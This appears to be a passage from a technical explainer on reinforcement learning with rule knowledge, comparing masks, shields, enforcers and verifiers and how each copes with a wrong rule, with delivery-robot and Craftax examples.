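| Rescaled Q-values with a lower limit on $\varepsilon$ | The agent learns its value but may not choose it if the gain is small | The agent may keep choosing it if the loss is small |
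| Hard mask or shield | The agent never tries it | The agent can learn to avoid it |
| Enforcer | The agent never tries it | The rules carry it out, so the agent can only avoid the situation |
| Verifier | The agent may learn it in training but can't use it | The rules may carry it out, and the agent no longer learns |
| Network trained on the rules | The network copies the mistake | The network copies the mistake |

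Suppose a rule wrongly states that the delivery robot needs a badge to open the lobby door. If the rule is used as a potential, the robot may waste time looking for a badge, but it can still try the door without one and find that it opens. If an enforcer applies the rule, the robot can never try the door without a badge, however long it trains.

The version that learns the rules doesn't solve this problem, and it also gives up the guarantee. On Fetch, the part of the network that decides when to grasp is trained only to match the rules, so a failed grasp doesn't correct it. The arm can only learn to avoid positions in which the wrong rule applies.

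If people discover the mistake, a verifier is the easiest to repair. The robot trained without the rules, so it may already know how to open the door and could do so as soon as the wrong rule is deleted. A robot trained with an enforcer has never learned when to open doors, so it needs a corrected rule and perhaps more training. Agents can become very dependent on a mask: when Zabounidis and colleagues removed it from the agents that had earned 45.6 in Craftax, the return dropped to −0.9. Agents that had also learned to predict which actions were valid earned 43.2 when they used their predictions instead of the mask. These predictions were about 99% accurate, which helps performance but doesn't guarantee safety.

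Some hard restrictions can partly improve with experience. The masking method of Han and colleagues can correct a misread digit, but they leave incorrect constraints to future work. A wrong precondition could even make the network read images less accurately. If the precondition permits a move that turns out to be illegal, training lowers the estimated probability that the precondition holds, and the network can do this only by reading the image differently. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* goes further by revising the shield itself.

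An agent that can unlearn a wrong rule can also unlearn a correct one if the reward conflicts with it. With H-PPO-Product, a rule recommending the permitted route would make the delivery robot more likely to find that route first. As the rule's influence faded, the robot could learn that the corridor earns more reward, and the method would not prevent it from going there.
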